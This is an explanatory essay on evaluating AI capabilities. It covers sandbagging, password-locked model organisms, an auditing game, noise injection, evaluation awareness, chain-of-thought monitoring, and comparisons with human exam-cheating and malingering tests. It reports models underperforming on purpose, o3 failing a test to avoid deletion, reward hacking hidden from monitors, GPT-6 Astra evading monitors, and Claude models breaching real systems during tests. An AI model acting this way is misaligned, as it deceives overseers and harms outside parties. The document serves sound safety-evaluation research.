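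Reporting 89% is fair if the people whose use of the model matters could also make ten attempts and tell which one had worked. A programmer can run the tests on ten versions of a program and keep the one that passes, but a patient given ten different diagnoses, one of them right, is hardly better off. The number of attempts also has to be realistic, since an attacker whose first failure sets off an alarm may not get a second.

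On a multiple-choice question with four options, ten independent random guesses would include the right answer 94% of the time, so counting the question as solved if any attempt succeeds measures almost nothing. The calculation also fails when a 20% success rate is an average over different problems. A model that always solves a fifth of the problems and never solves the rest still scores 20% after ten attempts.

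McFadyen and colleagues measured how feedback on whether an answer is correct affects a model's score. They let models submit many answers to the same question. On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions added 25 points when the model received this feedback after each one, and 9 points when it didn't. Even the 9-point gain was scored leniently, because the researchers counted a run as a success if any of its answers was right. When they counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most of the benchmarks.

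To reduce the effect of luck, McFadyen and colleagues counted a problem as solvable by a model only if the model solved it in at least two independent runs, usually out of five. If lucky guesses succeed in 5% of runs, a model has a 23% chance of at least one success in five, but only a 2% chance of two or more. The stricter rule can also miss real ability, because a model that can solve a problem 20% of the time will meet the rule only about 26% of the time.

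### Tools, time and further training

Models cannot complete some tasks without the right software, however often they try. METR's minimum is a command line whose output the model can see, room to reason in writing, and a way to handle tasks too long for the model to take in at once. McFadyen and colleagues handled long tasks by replacing older parts of the record with a summary the model wrote.

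The token budget for a test has to grow with the length of the task. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that the number of tokens a model needs rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. One of the institute's tests is a simulated attack on a computer network that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

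The token limit can change how long a task models appear able to handle. On the institute's shorter hacking tasks, the best models had an 80% chance of completing tasks of about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and tasks of about 14 hours with a limit of 50 million. The trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the higher limit, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens. An evaluator who uses the same limit every year to keep results comparable could therefore underestimate progress.

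Giving a model more tokens can be inexpensive. In UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. But each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. For example, if it rises from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, each doubling adds about 5 points, and the next 5 points take another 50 million tokens per attempt. The evaluator also has to pay for many tasks and several runs of each.

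The strongest remedy is to train the model further on examples of the task. This can correct a habit that no prompt removes, such as giving up early. It can also teach the model something new, so a higher score after training doesn't prove that the ability was there before. That may not matter much to an evaluator worried about misuse, because somebody who steals a model or downloads an open one can train it too. METR (2024) suggested adding a safety margin to test results for possible future improvements, and tried to estimate its size from the effect of OpenAI's later training on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

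### When a model underperforms on purpose

All these remedies assume that the model is trying, but a model may sandbag, or underperform on purpose. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an evaluation company, gave OpenAI's o3 a chemistry test with a hidden note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers but then submitted answers that earned a failing score. Nobody had told it to preserve itself, though the researchers' note gave it a reason to.

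That case is clear because researchers could read the model's reasoning. With only a score to go on, several explanations can look alike.

| Explanation | What usually separates it from the others |
|---|---|
| Inability | Better prompts, more attempts and a few examples make little difference |
| Refusal | The model declines to answer, where a sandbagging model gives a wrong or poor answer |
| Bad luck | The model succeeds on some later attempts under the same conditions |
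| Poor test conditions | Tools, time or a different answer format raise the score |
| Sandbagging | The model has the ability and uses it when the reason for underperforming is absent |

Bad luck is the easiest explanation for a low score to check, but checking it takes many attempts. A model with a 20% chance of success on each attempt fails ten times in a row about one time in nine. After ten failures in ten attempts, the evaluator can rule out only success rates above about 26% at the usual 95% confidence level.

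The last two rows are much harder to tell apart, since training or a new prompt can raise the score in both cases. To measure how often a detection method distinguishes them correctly, an evaluator needs some models whose hidden abilities are known.

### Building models with a known hidden ability

Researchers make such models themselves and call them model organisms, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people. The most common kind is a password-locked model, which is trained to do badly unless a certain password appears in the prompt. If it scores 30% without the password and 70% with it, its makers know that the lock lowers its score by 40 percentage points. They can then give the model to other researchers, without the password, and count how often those researchers detect the hidden ability.

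The comparison with the password matters because training a model to do badly can damage it. If the ability is gone, no method could recover it, and a detector is right to find nothing. The opposite problem is a lock that opens too easily. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that a method's success against a weak lock is evidence about the lock, but little evidence of how the method would do against a more capable model.

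A fair test also has to keep the password out of the detection method. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compares a model's internal activity when it is and isn't underperforming. The password would give the cleanest comparison, but an evaluator who had it wouldn't need the method. Instead, the study supplies the beginning of the model's answer, which recovers part of the hidden ability.

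In 2025, Hofstätter and colleagues used password-locked models to compare ways of recovering hidden abilities. Good prompts recovered much of the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but only further training worked on programming tasks, where the models had a tougher kind of lock. Multiple-choice results therefore overstate how well prompting works. However, Hofstätter and colleagues knew that every model had hidden abilities, so they did not risk wrongly flagging a model that had none.

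### Five models and two teams

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* tested whether people could detect models that sandbag, or deliberately score below their ability. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic split into two teams of three or four people. The red team prepared five models, two that sandbagged and three that were honest. The blue team had to identify the sandbagging models and the tests they sandbagged on, without knowing how many models sandbagged.

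The five tests covered reasoning, programming, science questions, hacking challenges and noughts and crosses. A model named Cedar sandbagged on many of them, while Oak did so only on the hacking challenges. The honest models had features that could look suspicious. Baobab used strange double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning. Yew was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, which the red team had padded to look larger. The blue team also had the original Llama 3.1 8B for comparison and knew it was honest.

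In the first phase, the blue team had 160 hours of work to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity. In the second, it had 80 more hours and could train the models. The table gives the team's estimate of the probability that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | Truth | After the first phase | After the second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
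| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Calling all five honest would have been right for three. After the first phase, the team was confident that Cedar was the only model fit for release. Its stated probabilities probably overstate its confidence, because the rules rewarded probabilities above 90% for sandbagging models, but that incentive doesn't change which models it suspected.

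The blue team had done much better in a practice round with simpler models. It caught one of the two sandbagging models, had some suspicion of the other and accused no honest model. It did worse in the final round because Cedar's mistakes looked like those of a weaker model, and the honest models looked odd.

### How the testers went wrong

The transcripts of honest models contained plenty of behaviour that looked suspicious. An AI system that helped read them suggested that Baobab's score of 49.9% on the science questions might be deliberate because it was so close to 50%. Yew kept repeating commands that had already failed, which is ordinary for a small model, but the blue team thought Yew was a large one and expected better. Markers who read a student's essay after a detector has flagged it could similarly mistake ordinary writing for evidence of AI use.

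Prompting also misled the team, which had expected a good prompt to help sandbagging models more than honest ones. Oak gained 8 points on the hacking challenges, so the team correctly suspected it, but Cedar typically gained less than some honest models. Because each model responded to different prompts, comparing the models with Llama 3.1 8B didn't help.

The most promising method in the first phase was a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity. The team trained probes to distinguish a model's activity when it was asked to play an honest character from its activity when it was asked to play a dishonest one. Cedar's probe scores were high on many tests, as they should have been. But Baobab's double negatives also triggered the probes, and Oak's probes didn't work at all. The blue team could see some of these faults but had no way to correct for them, so it gave the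 probes little weight. Its predictions would have been somewhat better if it had trusted them.

### Why training raised honest models' scores

In the second phase, the blue team trained models on a single example of Claude solving a problem from the test. Cedar's scores jumped, and the team changed its mind. The team ran out of time before it could train Yew at all or train Oak on the hacking challenges. When the researchers trained Oak on one hacking example after the game, its score rose by about 35 points.

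One example is too little to teach a model much science or hacking, so a jump in score afterwards should mean that the model already had the ability. But honest models also improved. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, and Llama 3.1 8B gained 10 on some of the reasoning tasks. These models had probably been scoring low for ordinary reasons, such as laying out their reasoning poorly, which the example corrected. The red team's training may also have lowered the honest models' scores by a few points, which the example could restore. In noughts and crosses, nearly every model could score close to 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and a model only had to repeat the moves it had seen.

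The size of the gain was also a poor guide to how much a model had been hiding. Oak's password raised its hacking score by only 13 points, less than the single example did. Part of that difference may be luck, since the blue team saved the model at several stages of training and kept the version with the best score.

The team hoped that training on one test would raise a sandbagging model's scores on the others and leave an honest model's scores unchanged. Training Cedar on a science question raised its hacking score by 17 points. But Oak, which sandbagged only on hacking, gained nothing there from examples of other tasks, so the team mistakenly judged it honest. A programming example also raised the reasoning score of Llama 3.1 8B, an honest model, by 10 points. Training the models not to refuse requests didn't help with any of the five.

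Taylor and colleagues conclude that sandbagging may be easier to remove than to detect. If a model scores 40% before training and 70% after, an evaluator measuring the model's capability should use the 70%, whatever the reason for the lower score. But a developer deciding whether to trust the model with important work needs to know why it first scored 40%. Suppose one model in 50 sandbags, and training exposes all of those but also raises the scores of 10% of honest models enough to make them look suspicious. Only about 17% of the suspicious models would then be sandbagging.

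The 10% figure is made up, because three honest models and one blue team are too few to estimate a false-positive rate. Both sandbagging models were also built from the same model, Llama 3.3 70B. The red team trained them directly to underperform, so neither had to reason about whether to do it. A model that did reason about it might reveal this in what it writes, as o3 did, or its underperformance might be harder to remove by training than a password lock.

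### Adding noise

*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2025) proposed a method that needs no examples. It adds random noise to a model's weights, the numbers learned in training. A model that isn't sandbagging should get steadily worse, but a sandbagging model may get better for a while, probably because the noise disrupts whatever is holding it back before doing much damage to the ability. In one setting, noise recovered the full performance of Mistral Large, a model with about 120 billion weights.

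Taylor and colleagues tried a variant of this on Cedar and Oak after their game. They divided each model's best score with noise by its score without noise, so a model that goes from 40% to 44% has a ratio of 1.10. The average ratio was 1.09 on tests where a model was sandbagging and 1.04 where it wasn't. The difference was statistically significant, but the ratios varied more than that between tests, so a single ratio would rarely show whether a model was sandbagging. Taking the best of many noisy scores also tends to push the ratio above 1 by chance.

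The same researchers had seen ratios of about 2 in models prompted to sandbag. Much of the disagreement may arise because noise seems to be good at disrupting an instruction but much less effective at undoing training. An evaluator wouldn't know in advance which of these caused a low score.

### When nobody can supply the right answers

Training on a correct example works only if somebody can produce one, and nobody may be able to for research problems beyond any human or trusted model. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models* describes a 2026 study by Ryd and colleagues that tested whether a weaker model could stand in for an expert. They trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to give wrong answers in up to 90% of cases. A second team tried to undo this using two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, as supervisors.

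Copying GPT-4o-mini's answers recovered 85% to 94% of the stronger model's full performance, although many of those answers must have been wrong. With Llama 3.1 8B as the supervisor, recovery on olympiad mathematics fell to 40%. Reinforcement learning alone, in which the supervisor grades the model's own answers and training makes highly graded ones more likely, almost always failed because the model learned to write wrong answers that the supervisor graded highly. Copying followed by reinforcement learning recovered 88% to 99%, even with the weaker supervisor. The copying seems to have made the model attempt correct answers again, which the grading could then reward.

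Ten correct examples did nearly as well, recovering 83% to 99%. An evaluator who can get even a few reliable answers should probably start with those. The tasks were short, and The Decoder notes that a long project would give a model many more chances to make mistakes on purpose.

The method was much less effective when the model could tell training from real use. With the weaker supervisor, recovery fell from 88% to 36% in mathematics and from 99% to 60% in science. In some runs the model answered correctly during training but went back to sandbagging afterwards.

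### Models that recognise tests

Many current models can tell when they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. O'Brien cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for the previous model. These figures are less informative without the false-positive rates, since a model that took every conversation for a test would identify 100% of evaluations. Opus 4.6 disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

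Newer models don't all follow that pattern. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its Sonnet 5 was significantly more likely than earlier models to mention being tested. Apollo Research found signs of test awareness in 41.1% of its samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at a high reasoning setting, according to Forkast, a news site. These results come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the models. The Opus 4.6 results suggest that a model may recognise far more tests than it mentions, so a low rate of mentions is weak evidence that a model rarely recognises tests.

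A model that recognises a test may use that knowledge to raise its score, as Opus 4.6 did when it recognised BrowseComp and looked for the answers. Evaluators need to know whether a model would instead use the knowledge to score lower, and whether they would notice. OpenAI tested the second question by pushing GPT-6 Astra to evade the company's monitors, and found that it could underperform in evaluations without detection. Astra was also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write anything incriminating in its reasoning, which is where o3's sandbagging had been visible. This is evidence that Astra can underperform undetected under pressure from its testers, but not that it does so unprompted. However, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns readers to interpret the absence of observed failures alongside its findings on evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring.

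A low score is less reassuring if a model might underperform on purpose. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is as likely as not to have some dangerous ability, and that a model with the ability would fail the test 5% of the time by chance. A failure then lowers the probability that the model has the ability from 50% to about 5%. Now suppose there is also a 20% chance that a capable model would recognise the test and underperform. A capable model would then fail 24% of the time, and a failure would lower the probability only to 19%. The evaluator has to guess the 20%, because no experiment has measured it for a model that its makers hadn't trained or pushed to underperform.

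Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* suggests a way to avoid relying on the suspect model's own score. The developer builds and tests a substitute that is at least as dangerous as the original might be in real use if it had been sandbagging. If the substitute can't do serious harm, the developer doesn't need to know whether the original was sandbagging. But the developer must correctly judge how capable the substitute needs to be, and new training methods or better agent software could make the substitute too weak a stand-in after the test.

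## What the human case implies for testing AI systems

Examiners and doctors were dealing with people who hide help or hold back effort long before anyone tested a language model. Their experience supports an argument about AI evaluation with four premises:

1. If a candidate succeeds under conditions that exclude help, the candidate has the ability.
2. If a candidate fails, the ability is absent only if the candidate tried and had suitable means.
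3. As human and AI work converge, the finished product alone becomes weaker evidence of who or what produced it.
4. Penalising a visible sign of misconduct can remove the sign and leave the conduct.

If these premises hold, an evaluator should treat a clean success as a minimum measure of a model's capability, and find out why a model failed before reporting that it can't do something. The evaluator should also record how the model worked, and developers should avoid training the model to make those records look good. Each premise needs some qualification, though.

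### Success without help

For both students and models, a success shows more than a failure, because a failure doesn't rule out success with a prompt, tool or attempt that nobody has tried. However, it is hard to know whether the test conditions excluded help. Neither an exam hall nor a sealed computer keeps out answers memorised beforehand.

Evaluators can also be wrong about whether a test environment is isolated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the open internet. Anyone who scored those runs as offline tests would have been wrong about what resources the models had.

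Elicitation can supply part of the ability it is meant to draw out. Prompting a model to check its work is fair, but naming the key step of a proof gives away part of the answer. Whoever wrote the prompt then deserves some of the credit, as an examiner would after giving a student the same hint in an oral exam.

### People who fake inability

Unlike university examiners, neuropsychologists often have to ask whether someone failed a test on purpose. They test memory and other mental functions after a brain injury, and a patient claiming compensation may gain from a low score.

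Many of them use forced-choice tests. In a typical one, the patient looks at 50 pictures and then sees 50 pairs, each with one picture from the set and one new picture. The patient has to pick the familiar one every time. Someone who remembers nothing can only guess and should get about 25 right. The probability of getting k or fewer right out of n by guessing is

P(X ≤ k) = [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, k)] / 2ⁿ

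where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. For 15 right out of 50, the probability is about 0.3%. The likelier explanation is that the patient recognised many of the pictures and deliberately chose the others, which requires knowing the answers.

The 0.3% is the false-positive rate for honest patients who remember nothing at all. Most people with real memory problems remember enough to score well above 25, so their false-positive rate is lower.

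The rule is less likely to catch patients who fake fewer wrong answers. A patient who knows every answer but gives the right one only 20% of the time will score 15 or less, and so be caught, in 97% of tests. If the patient gives the right answer 30% of the time, the rule catches 57% of tests, and at 40% it catches only 10%.

Clinicians therefore also use cut-offs far above chance. On the Test of Memory Malingering, which uses 50 pictures in this way, a score below 45 on the second round raises suspicion. The test looks hard, but most patients with real injuries find it easy. Sollman and Berry (2011), in *Detection of Inadequate Effort on Neuropsychological Testing*, pooled studies of five forced-choice tests and found an average detection rate of 69% and a false-positive rate of 10%. Many of the fakers in such studies are volunteers told to fake, so the detection rate for real claimants could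 differ.

If 100 of 1,000 patients are faking, a test with those error rates flags 69 of them and 90 honest patients, so only 43% of its flags are correct. If 400 are faking, 82% of its flags are correct. The false-positive rate is also higher for people with dementia, who can fall below a cut-off while trying their best.

### Why a score at chance proves nothing

A score of 25 out of 50 can come from a patient with no memory, one who answers without looking, or one who remembers everything but deliberately gets half the answers wrong. The score alone does not favor any of these explanations.

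In a clinic, a score of 25 is still suspicious because hardly anyone with a mild injury does that badly. Clinicians know this only from years of testing honest patients, and an evaluator with a new model has no comparable group. Models of a similar size offer some guidance, but in the auditing game the honest models also had low scores that looked deliberate.

Evaluators can look for scores below chance in multiple-choice tests of AI, provided they first rule out some innocent causes. On a test of 50 two-choice questions, a model that always picks option A will score 15 if A is right 15 times. Evaluators can correct for this by asking each question again with the options swapped, so that a model that always picks A gets exactly half right. A model can also score below chance on questions about popular misconceptions without deliberately underperforming, because it has learned the wrong answers.

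The shortfall also has to be larger than guessing would be likely to produce on that number of questions. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, one model scored 29.6% on logic questions where guessing would give 33%. The test would need roughly 1,200 questions for that score to be as unlikely by chance as 15 out of 50. Asking 50 questions 24 times each wouldn't be enough, because the same mistakes would recur.

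A model that recognises the test might avoid scoring below chance by working out what guessing would score and aiming for that. This is harder for a patient who doesn't know how an amnesiac performs. Programming and other open-ended tasks have no chance level, but an evaluator can create one by repeatedly showing the model two programs, one with a serious bug, and asking which one works. If the model picks the broken program far more than half the time, it can probably tell them apart. That would reveal a hidden ability to judge programs, though not necessarily to write them.

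### What the finished work can show

If AI essays become more like student essays, even the best possible text detector will get worse. But the two are converging unevenly, and good detectors still catch nearly all the prose that chatbots write from plain prompts.

Short answers have never given much evidence of how they were produced. If the answer to a problem is 42, a student writes the same number whether they derived it, copied it from a friend or got it from a chatbot. Likewise, an evaluator who sees only a model's final answer can't tell whether the model solved the problem, remembered the solution or looked it up.

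Cheating used to be easier to spot because the answer seemed too good for whoever gave it. A teacher notices a brilliant essay from a weak student, and an evaluator would have noticed a small model suddenly solving an olympiad problem. A leaked answer no longer stands out once a model could plausibly have solved the problem itself. This kind of cheating therefore becomes harder to spot as models improve, even if they cheat no more often.

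Some finished work does contain traces of its origin, such as the convoluted proof that both ChatGPT and dozens of Brown students produced. For some purposes, such as establishing that a theorem is true, the origin doesn't matter, because a proof that a computer has checked is correct whoever wrote it. But the proof doesn't show whether the model found it without help.

### Penalising the sign

Since the answer alone may not reveal cheating, developers also read the reasoning that many models write before they answer. In 2025, OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* reported a test for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score through a shortcut without doing the task properly. GPT-4o read the reasoning that another model, o3-mini, wrote during programming tasks, and caught far more reward hacking than monitoring only o3-mini's actions and outputs did. GPT-4o was the weaker model, so a monitor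 doesn't have to be as capable as the model it monitors.

In October 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reported that a penalty for taking shortcuts had also affected a model's written reasoning during training, so Google had accidentally penalised the model for mentioning them. The details come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The figures are from a small training run that was not part of any production model, so they don't describe Argon itself.

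| Over the course of training | Change |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related wording in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of reward hacking in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who tracked only the wording would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half. If the signs in the solutions fairly measure how often the model took shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts it took at the start, it took 126 by the end. The number it took without mentioning them rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. A monitor that caught every mentioned shortcut and no others would have caught 89% of all shortcuts at the start and 64% by the end.

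In a comparable run where the penalty process no longer had access to the reasoning, the wording stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention shortcuts less, but two small runs can't show how large the effect would be in a production model. Dragan and Popa give the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

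A university that punishes stock chatbot phrases could get a similar result. Students would use fewer of those phrases, but the university couldn't tell from this whether fewer students were using chatbots.

Penalising a sign of misconduct can also reduce the misconduct itself. In *CoT Monitoring*, light training pressure from a monitor made agents more capable and better behaved. Under heavy pressure, they learned to hide their intentions and kept taking shortcuts. A developer needs a second measure that the penalty doesn't affect to know which has happened. Google could see the problem because it had also examined the solutions.

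A model's reasoning can become misleading even when training doesn't penalise misconduct. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes open models trained with a common penalty for drifting too far from their earlier behaviour. The models learned to cheat while writing reasoning that described solving the problem honestly. Perhaps the penalty favoured honest-looking reasoning because it was closest to how they had written before.

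Developers can follow the advice not to penalise signs of cheating more easily than universities can. A developer can leave the model's reasoning unpenalised and correct the behaviour another way, for instance by fixing the loophole that let the shortcut earn a reward. A university can hardly ignore a confession in a student's process log just to keep future logs candid.

### Comparing the methods

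| With people | With AI systems | What carries over | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process logs | Reasoning traces and logs of actions | A record can expose help that the answer hides | Training can change what a model writes in its reasoning |
| Oral follow-ups | Adaptive probing, in which each question depends on the last answer | Changing the problem can expose a memorised answer | An evaluator can put each question to a fresh copy of the model |
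| Supervision | Sealed test environments | Both fail if help gets in unnoticed | A proctor may deter a student, but a seal has to work even if nothing deters the model |

Like a keystroke log, a reasoning trace may not show where an answer came from, because the written steps may not be the ones that produced it. How far to trust a trace also depends on the model. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over what it writes in its reasoning than any current model. Nobody knew this when the model was released, because the benchmark that measures such control didn't exist yet.

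Logs of actions are harder for a model to falsify, but there can be far too many to read. After its security incidents, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Finding four out of four is encouraging, but at the usual 95% confidence level, the true detection rate could be as low as 47%. An earlier, narrower search had missed the transcripts that contained the fourth incident.

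Adaptive probing of an AI model has a clear advantage over an oral exam because the evaluator can return to the same point in a conversation as often as needed and try a different question each time. A student remembers the earlier questions, so their order matters, and a hint can't be taken back. Evaluators could also measure the error rates of probing, which are unknown for oral exams, by training some models on the answers to particular questions and seeing how often probing identifies those models.

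An AI test that isn't isolated from outside systems can put outsiders at risk, which a badly supervised exam seldom does. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. The institute deliberately left internet access on, which was its standard practice at the time, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer allows internet access by default in such tests.

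### What only an evaluator can do

Evaluators can copy a model, which lets them run experiments that no examiner could run on a student. Suppose an evaluator gives a test to 200 copies of a model without mentioning any consequences, and to another 200 after telling them that a high score will lead to restrictions. If the success rates are 60% and 45%, the difference is 15 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 25 points. The copies were identical, so the message must have caused most or all of the difference. The same experiment on two groups of students would also have to account for differences between the students.

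The comparison detects only underperformance that the message triggers. A model that holds back in both conditions would score the same in each, and so would one that recognizes the experiment. The 400 copies also share the same training and blind spots, so they are not equivalent to 400 separate candidates. More runs give a better estimate of how this model behaves on these tasks but provide little evidence about the next model.

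Evaluators can also train a model on examples or look at its internal activity, which the blue team in the auditing game did with mixed success. These are advantages, but evaluators cannot rely on two assumptions that exams depend on.

Tests of people usually assume that the candidate wants to do well. Training usually rewards a model for high scores, which is a reason to expect both effort and shortcuts. Training can also teach a model to think about how it is graded. OpenAI calls this "metagaming", meaning reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario the model has been given. It found an increase in metagaming across alignment tests, capability tests and games. OpenAI considers metagaming harmless in itself but necessary for a model to get around monitoring, and warns that it may not stay readable in the model's reasoning.

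The other assumption is that sanctions deter cheating. A student who knows that cheating can lead to expulsion may decide against it. A developer who retrains a model after catching it cheating is changing the model rather than deterring it, and Google's accident shows that retraining can change the wrong thing. Threats can also backfire, as o3's deliberate failure on the chemistry test showed.

### What METR was willing to conclude

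Evaluators still have to draw conclusions from evidence with all these faults. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* assessed whether the company's models might cause a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims nobody intended. The company called the risk low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

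Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined that claim for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

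These positions are consistent, because an evaluator doesn't have to know a model's aims if the model can't cause a catastrophe whatever they are. Similarly, an exam board can accept a result from a poorly supervised room if nobody could have brought in anything useful.

But the conclusion that risk is low then depends heavily on the capability evidence, and therefore on whether the models failed because they lacked the ability. Anthropic itself lists as limitations that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes and may recognise tests more often. Either would weaken the case for low risk. Neither possibility makes METR's best guess unreasonable, since a model would have to hide a large ability across many tests and in ordinary use, but they explain why METR offered only a best guess.

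The review was also limited because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report. They describe their review as relatively lightweight. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

METR had used evidence from outside the tests in an earlier review. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It doubted that Anthropic's alignment assessment was sensitive enough, partly because the model might have recognised the tests and partly because the assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour. METR said it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

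Ordinary use is a valuable check because it doesn't depend on a test that the model might recognise. Similarly, an employer can judge a graduate with doubtful exam results by their work. Weeks of use without an incident are good evidence against frequent, visible misbehaviour, but much weaker evidence about rare situations.

The same evidence can support one conclusion and leave another open. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR had extensive access to non-public data for this review. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most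 of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Readers can therefore see what METR concluded but can't check most of the reasoning. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that this is a poor basis for safety standards. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and it is hard to tell whether a model that scores well on an alignment benchmark has merely been trained to game it.
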